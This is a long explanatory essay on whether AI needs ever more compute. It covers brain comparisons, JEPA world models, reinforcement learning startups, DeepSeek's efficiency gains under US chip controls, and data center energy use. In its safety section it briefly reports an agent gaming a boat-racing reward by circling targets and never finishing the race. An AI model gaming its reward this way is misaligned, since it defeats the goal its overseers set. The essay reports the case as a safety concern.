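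Even so, Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's lead over the LSTM grow with model size in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A developer can train a new design at several small sizes to check whether it improves faster with size than existing designs before paying for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, so their result doesn't prove that this would work for an untried method.

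Economists have tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for less compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Frontier developers increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 while their compute was also growing, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare what the teams discover, though they acknowledge this would be expensive.

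Researchers and compute are also becoming harder to distinguish, because AI systems now do some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that relied on human researchers could save that compute, but it would have to compete with laboratories that can add AI researchers by adding chips.

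## Could general AI systems be built with far less compute?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A 1,000-watt AI chip adds about 2,400 watts to a data center's power draw once servers, networking and cooling are included, or 120 times what a brain uses. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, and the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle data center can use that much in 12 seconds. People can do most kinds of cognitive work, so intelligence that broad doesn't require as much electricity as developers now use.

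People also learn from much less data. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 365 million words, and Chinchilla's training text was almost 3,000 times as long. There is also a large gap in driving. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, notes that its author needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a license in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Driving the road miles alone would take more than six million hours at 30 miles an hour.

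### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it may still do a great deal of computing. Nobody knows how many operations it performs, and estimates differ by factors of thousands. At 10^15 operations per second, a mid-range estimate, it would perform about 6 × 10^23 in 20 years, roughly the number used to train Chinchilla. If that estimate is right, the brain's main advantage might be its hardware, and a brain-like method running on today's chips would save much less compute than the 20-watt figure suggests.

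In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why people learn so much more efficiently than models. Sutskever replied that people are proof "that it can be done", but acknowledged that human neurons might "do more compute than we think".

Evolution may also have done much of the learning in advance. Natural selection shaped the brain's initial structure over hundreds of millions of years, while a developer would need compute for any comparable search. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, and points out that at five he could probably already recognize cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them quickly. He infers that people have a better learning method.

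That inference is reasonable but not certain, because mathematics may draw on older abilities such as planning and language. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suggested to Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world.

Even if a better method exists, the brain's example doesn't show how to build it. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a learning algorithm loosely based on neurons, in the late 1950s. Every large language model uses its descendants, which still need vast amounts of data. A developer that waited for a brain-like method might wait anywhere from five to fifty years.

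Another reply is that developers can copy a trained model, whereas each person must be educated separately. A training run that drew 200 megawatts for six months would use as much energy as 250,000 brains do in 20 years. Divided among ten million users, that would be about 88 kilowatt-hours each, or 2.5% of what one brain uses in 20 years. These figures leave out the energy used for experiments and for answering users. This is a good argument that large training runs can be worth the energy they use, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. People who live near a data center are also affected by its total energy use, however many users share the benefit.

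### The case that scaling is on course

AI systems have improved quickly enough that a new method may not be needed. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a month of full-time work in less than ten months.

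The results in mathematics are even more impressive. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

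AI also does a growing share of AI research. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

These results are strong evidence that current research programs are still producing large gains, but weaker evidence that adding chips is enough, because developers also improved their methods over the same period, for example by introducing reasoning models in 2024. If supporters count every new method as part of scaling, no result could show that scaling is insufficient.

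Recent models also show signs of a persistent weakness. Epoch AI gave six of them tasks drawn from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

### The case that something is missing

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspected that developers make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, so scores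 rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever predicted that 100 times the scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes almost three years to grow 100-fold, so this prediction can't be fully tested until late 2028. *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that he clarified three days after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements and not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. A year later, progress has not stalled, and Epoch AI's results fit his view that test scores overstate what models can do at work. He also complained that models fix one bug by bringing back another, but that weakness matters less now that models can often finish programming tasks that take a person a full day.

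LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, makes the bolder prediction that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that models succeed with language because "language is easy", while the physical world is much harder. As evidence, he pointed to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

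LeCun also said he could not imagine building agents without a world model, meaning a system that can predict the consequences of the agent's actions. Agents built on language models have since improved a lot, which is evidence against his view unless language models contain world models.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models form accurate internal representations of the world. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside the model, although its training data had never included one. Another team trained models that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York City, but the models' internal map was full of impossible routes.

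Language models are also getting better at physical tasks. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that a version of Gemini 4 scored 87% on a test of reasoning about physical scenes, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test. Neither result shows that a language model can control a robot well enough to clean a house, so LeCun could still be right about the physical world.

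Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between LeCun's and the optimists'. In January 2026 he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and that AGI was five to 10 years away. He named several gaps, including learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and planning. In a later interview quoted by Transformer, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

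Hassabis's timescale runs to 2031 at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge. Planning has clearly improved, but the main models still don't keep learning after training. He also set a demanding test for creativity, requiring AI to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures. The invariant subspace result doesn't meet that test, because mathematicians had already posed the question.

The optimists' predictions haven't all come true either. Amodei predicted at the same meeting that models would replace all software developers' work within a year. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But engineers still directed and reviewed its work.

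### World models that predict summaries

LeCun's preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen next, whereas a language model predicts the next token and many video models predict pixels. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A predictor takes that list and a proposed action, and forecasts the list for the next image. Training reduces the gap between the forecast and the encoder's list for the real next image.

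This lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But if the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the forecast would always be right and the model would be useless. Researchers prevent this by training the encoder separately and then freezing it, or by adding a penalty that keeps the numbers varied.

To plan, a robot starts with a picture of its goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the summary of that picture. It carries out the first action or first few, looks again, and makes a new plan.

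Long plans are difficult because small errors add up. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), co-written by LeCun and several others at AMI Labs, addresses this by stacking several models, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level version used less compute to plan. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%. In a block-pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

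Models of this kind can be very cheap to train. *UniJEPA* (2026) describes one with 15 million parameters that takes a few hours on a single GPU. But JEPA also improves with scale. At Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. In simulated kitchens, harder abilities appeared only with more training compute:

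| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a chosen position | about 10^20 |
| Moving the arm while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10^21 |
| Pushing an object toward a target | about 10^22 |

The largest run took 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about a sixth of what Chinchilla took, and the encoder came ready-trained. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 67% of attempts but managed to pick one up and place it elsewhere in only 27%. Zholus and colleagues also compared it with two robot models that follow written instructions. The better of those two succeeded at picking and placing 53% of the time but never managed simply to lift an object. (The comparison is loose, since the systems had different training and received their goals in different forms.)

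Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is training compute and E is again the irreducible error. Unlike in the simpler scaling laws, the exponent itself changes as compute grows. With their values for real-robot video, raising compute from 10^22 to 10^23 would remove about two-thirds of the reducible error but only about 5% of the total. They concluded that their models were close to the limit of what their present training and data could achieve.

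Further progress with JEPA will probably take more data, and video of everyday physical tasks is harder to find than text. Startups already pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry, according to Transformer. Developers using JEPA might therefore need much less text, but present evidence suggests they would have to scale up video and robot recordings instead, along with compute.

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reported that Mahmoud Assran, a senior author of the RoboJEPA paper, has joined the company. But as of mid-November 2026, AMI Labs had announced no products, models or benchmark results, and its leaders didn't expect to have anything to sell for about five years, according to FutureSearch. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models "complementary, not replaceable", a more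 modest claim than LeCun's.

### Learning from experience alone

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, wants to train AI without any human data. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build systems that learn everything by acting and observing the results. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to models that have first learned from human text.

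The best precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver worked on at DeepMind in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The same algorithm mastered other board games, although it had to learn each one from scratch.

Learning this way removes the need for human text but can take a lot of compute. Sutskever explained to Patel that a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, so it learns relatively little from each attempt. A value function could help by estimating partway through whether an attempt is going well. If a model gives up on an approach after 1,000 steps, it could learn from the failure then, without waiting for a final answer. Sutskever expects a value function to speed up training but not to enable anything that would be impossible without it.

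OpenAI's Dota 2 program also used reinforcement learning, and it kept improving as the team added processor cores. If learning from experience alone works outside games, developers would have good reason to scale up practice. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can run practice games very quickly. There is no comparable simulator for running a hospital, and practicing on real patients would be slow and dangerous.

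Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026. It has no product and probably won't have one for a long time, according to Transformer, so there is no evidence yet of how much compute its approach needs.

### Learning from less data

Of these companies, Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, aims most directly to train AI with much less data and compute. It raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Flourish, another startup, was reportedly seeking about $500 million in May for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

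Saving data and saving compute can conflict. Under the Hoffmann formula, matching Chinchilla's error with half the data would require a model about five times as large and about 2.5 times the training compute. To save both, a developer needs a method that learns more from each example, which would change the formula's constants.

Flapping Airplanes has no product, and its founders have described work more modest than the company's aim. They are writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Co-founder Asher Spector said that getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". That may be true, but at fivefold growth a year, developers' training compute increases by 10% in about three weeks.

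Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also wants more efficient learning. He described the goal to Patel as "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a system that starts with little knowledge but can quickly learn any job. SSI has raised about $8 billion but had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). One of its investors had said in August that a launch was imminent. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model would update its parameters as it read, which might reduce the number of chips developers need.

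SSI is also buying more compute. In July Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to give it access to about ten times as much as before. Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier prediction of a return to research "just with big computers", and suggests that he sees new ideas as something to scale rather than a way to avoid scaling.

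### Combining language models with symbols

Early AI programs worked with symbols and explicit rules. In the 1970s, for example, researchers interviewed doctors and turned what they learned into a program with hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing bacterial infections. People could follow the program's reasoning, but it lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

Neurosymbolic systems combine such rules with neural networks. The neural network might suggest an idea that a symbolic program then checks or stores in a map of related concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Unreasonable Labs, argues that a language model can only recombine what it already contains, because its parameters don't change after training. A map of concepts could keep growing as the system works.

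Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026, about 1% of what AMI Labs raised. In its main public example, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the company's system suggested a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporters put the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar suggestion. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the system's symbolic part made a difference.

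Mathematics is a better example of what symbolic programs can contribute. A developer can use a proof checker, which applies exact logical rules, to establish with near certainty whether a model's argument works. But the argument has to come from elsewhere, and in the invariant subspace case it came from a large language model. That also makes Cao's claim that language models can't produce truly new ideas harder to defend. Systems like these need as much compute as the language models inside them, so they are more likely to add to scaling than to replace it.

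### Would a cheaper method be safe?

A method that needs less compute might also be harder to control. Marblestone argues that language models absorb a rough approximation of human values from their training text, and that this makes them fairly easy to turn into honest and helpful assistants. He told Transformer that a system closer to the brain "might be pretty dangerous".

Systems that learn only from experience have no such starting point, so their behavior depends heavily on how people define success. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it drove in circles hitting them and never finished the race. The same kind of mistake would be much more serious in a system that ran a power grid.

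Marblestone's argument compares today's models with systems that don't exist yet, so there is little evidence to test it. The advantage he sees in language models may also shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to human text. JEPA planners fall between the two kinds of system. People give them an explicit goal, which makes it easier to see what they are trying to achieve, but a planner that learned only from video would know little about which ways of reaching that goal people would object to.

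Another problem with methods that need little compute is that many more groups could use them. If a general system needed only a few hundred chips, governments would find it much harder to know who was building one. A developer that cared about safety as well as cost might therefore prefer a method it understood to a cheaper one it didn't.

### What evidence would settle the question?

The best evidence that scaling is the fastest route to general AI but not the only one would be a system that matched a current frontier model across many kinds of work with perhaps a hundredth of the compute. That figure would have to include the compute used for failed experiments and for training any larger model the system learned from. Matching an old model would be weaker evidence, because the compute needed for a given ability already falls over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it falls 100-fold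 in about two and a half years, partly because of what developers learn from large experiments.

A small laboratory might be able to find a method that needs far less compute. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after others had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A patient developer might therefore discover a more efficient method with little compute but need more compute to confirm that it works.

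Showing that scaling is necessary would be harder, because no number of failures can rule out an undiscovered method. The evidence for necessity would be stronger if well-funded laboratories with very different designs kept finding that an ability appeared only above roughly the same amount of compute. The RoboJEPA experiments are weak evidence for such a threshold, since no model of any size could push an object toward a target with much less than 10^22 operations. But all those models shared one design and one encoder, so a different design might need far less.

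Findings in neuroscience could also change the odds that general AI can be built with far less compute. If the human brain turned out to perform 10^18 operations a second, 20 years of thinking would take about 1,000 times as much compute as training Chinchilla. The brain, the only general intelligence known to exist, would then be an example of large-scale computing that uses very little power.

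## What have developers with fewer chips achieved?

American limits on chip sales to China have created a rough natural experiment. Since October 2022, Chinese developers have had more trouble than American ones getting the best AI chips, for reasons unrelated to the research methods they prefer. If scarcity leads developers to efficient methods, it should have done so in China.

### The controls and their gaps

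The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send China any chip that was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H800, that was about as powerful as its leading H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted the H800 too, so Chinese companies could freely buy it for only part of 2023.

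Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to much of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. That spring it also began requiring licenses for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented in the summer.

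In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the sales carried a 25% tariff. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half of its US shipments. In May, BIS guidance (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply companies headquartered in China, even outside the country.

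For most of this time, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On November 16, 2026, the bureau issued a rule against this. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Chinese developers released all the models discussed below before the rule was issued.

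### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800 chips in less than two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives test results for V3 that are comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the saving came from a design known as a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to small networks, the experts, and the model selects only a few of these for each token. About 37 billion parameters work on any one token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so V3's initial training took about

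6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, it would have taken 18 times as many.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. When a transformer generates an answer, it stores numbers about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, these numbers take up much of a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip can serve. V3 stores fewer numbers for each token and reconstructs the rest, which mainly reduces the cost of inference.

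DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of the multiplication in training. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and are faster to multiply, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

The H800's slow connections were a particular problem for this design, because the experts are on different chips and must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek wrote software that sends the data while the chips are calculating. This software is the clearest sign that the controls shaped its research, since developers with H100s had less need for it. DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts is weaker evidence, because researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, were already publishing work on the design in 2017.

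Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Its training took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times V3's 2.788 million, and used better chips, but V3 performed at least as well, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Llama was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at 405 billion parameters per token took between 11 and 12 times as many operations as V3's training. Each chip therefore did about the same amount of work per hour in both runs, and V3 needed fewer chip-hours almost entirely because it used fewer parameters per token. The slower connections between V3's chips probably cancelled out the speed gained from using 8-bit numbers.

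V3 also fits the scaling laws better than it first appeared to. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used ordinary scaling formulas to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. V3's initial training took about a third more compute than Google had used for PaLM in 2022.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its well-known $5.576 million training cost for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its technical report that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. For example, the chips for a cluster of 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million if each cost $30,000.

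The missing research could easily have cost several times as much as the final run. If the final run made up about the same share of DeepSeek's research compute spending as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, the total was about $25 million to $45 million.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how experiments add to the compute used in development. To choose a single training setting, the team tested four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These tests took almost 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times the 5,000 that DeepSeek counted for V3's post-training, the final stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

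*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, at $294,000. This doesn't include training V3, whose base model was the starting point for R1, or the preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each problem, then trained it to make attempts like those that scored above the group's average more often and attempts like the others less often. This method needs no value function, which is usually a second model about as large as the first, so DeepSeek saved the compute for training one. A first version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition for American high school students.

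### Larger models since then

DeepSeek kept working on efficiency while also scaling up its models. With a million tokens of text in its prompt, V4-Pro, released as a preview in April 2026, needs 27% as much compute per token and a tenth as much attention memory as the earlier V3.2. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its initial training therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, almost three times as many as V3's.

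Other Chinese developers have done the same. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion parameters per token, so each token takes nearly three times as much compute as in V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that K3, unlike R1, was not priced below its American rivals.

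Chinese developers evidently want more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an incentive to say this, since he would benefit if the United States lifted the controls.

### How far behind are they?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind, compared with 130 days for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

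Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its own capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
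| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers tune their models to public tests. Developers also wait a while before releasing their newest models, so the true gap between laboratories may be wider. Not every developer of open-weight models is short of chips. Amazon, which has far more compute than Moonshot, released the best American open-weight model in December 2026, and Raschka found that it was 175 days behind.

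The lag is small compared with the known difference in compute. V4-Pro's initial training used about a quarter as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B's did 21 months earlier, but DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was only three to six months behind the frontier. American developers rarely disclose the compute behind their current models, so the ratio of V4-Pro's compute to that of today's frontier models is unknown.

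### What muddies the experiment

Comparing Chinese and American developers does not isolate the effect of access to chips, partly because distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

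Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute like distillation because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

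A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and the documents show that distillation is common but not how much it contributed to any leading model. R1's first version is some evidence against the American view, because it was trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples. But its base model could have been trained on text written by American models that people had posted online.

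Chinese developers also build on published research, including the transformer and Hoffmann's scaling law. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. American developers can therefore apply DeepSeek's efficiency methods to much larger clusters.

The chip shortage was also milder than one would expect from the rules. DeepSeek prepared for R1 on A100s that High-Flyer had bought before the 2022 controls covered them. Others could rent chips abroad, and some may have obtained them illegally. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are seeking records on a Singapore investigation into diverted Nvidia chips. Chinese-made chips are a partial substitute, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026)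 describes further training of V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The effect of scarcity is hardest to separate from that of talent. DeepSeek may have made V3 efficient because it had few chips, or because it had unusually good engineers who, even with more chips, would have saved compute and used it to train a larger model. Looking only at China's most successful developers also exaggerates the effect of scarcity, since others had the same shortage and produced nothing comparable.

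### Following and leading

Even if DeepSeek had done everything without outside help, it would still have benefited from knowing what was possible. If a leader tries ten approaches at $50 million each and only one works, it spends $500 million. A follower that can tell which one worked spends $50 million, even though its method is no more efficient. A follower that also distills the leader's model may spend less.

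The history of open-weight models fits this pattern. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides it into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a frontier developer made the first advance, and others worked out how it was done. Open-weight models took about eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of agents. The comparison relies on test scores, and Cloutier and colleagues still preferred a closed model for their own work.

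A developer that follows another's lead may still have to invent its own methods. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, so DeepSeek had to find a method that worked. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that models could learn to reason this way, and it released R1 four months after o1-preview came out. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

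Epoch AI found that American developers built every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 onward. The experiment therefore shows that developers can reach a known capability with much less compute, but it includes no case of a developer with few chips reaching a new frontier first. That doesn't prove it impossible, since a developer that can catch up within months has little reason to explore a slower route. A patient developer with nobody to follow would have to test the approaches that fail as well as those that work, but it could spread the tests over more years and use fewer chips for each.

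## What does the build-out cost people outside the industry?

A developer that used fewer chips would save money and spare other people some of the pollution and grid expense of generating electricity. Data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. One terawatt-hour supplies about 95,000 American homes for a year.

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) released in April 2026, reports that data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh. The IEA expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, still projected that data centers' total demand would roughly double by 2030, according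 to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

A 3% share worldwide can still mean a very large share in one region. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), reports from the same *Outlook* that fewer than 100 AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom at its peak. In some fast-growing markets, the planned data centers would, if all built, use more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Worldwide, though, cooling buildings accounts for over 40% of the growth in energy demand to 2035 in all three of the IEA's scenarios, and data centers are not the main cause of that growth.

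Efficiency gains have not stopped the growth in energy use. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and people are doing more of both. Some of this increase is probably a rebound effect, in which people use something more because efficiency has made it cheaper.

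The IEA expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, and *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that AI is the main reason. *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that American data centers may get 60% of their power from gas, while China turns to coal. In April the IEA projected emissions of about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the current level but only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation worldwide.

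### Two ways to count a company's emissions

A company can report the emissions from its electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the site. Market-based accounting uses the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including certificates from wind and solar farms elsewhere.

Suppose a data center uses 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If the company buys certificates for 90,000 MWh of wind power, its market-based emissions fall to about 4,000 tonnes, though the same power plants may be running as before.

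Neither number shows how much the company changed the world's emissions. If the wind farm already existed and would have run anyway, buying the certificates didn't reduce emissions. If the company's contract paid for a new wind farm that displaced gas power, the purchase may have avoided most of the 36,000 tonnes. Timing matters too, because a solar farm can't supply a data center at night without storage.

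Microsoft's location-based emissions from electricity were almost 10 million tonnes in its 2024 financial year, while its market-based emissions were about 0.26 million. Google's data centers used 30.8 TWh in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2020. Amazon reported about 68 million tonnes of emissions for 2024, but that includes its warehouses, deliveries and suppliers, so the total is a poor measure of emissions from its data centers.

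### A price for the damage

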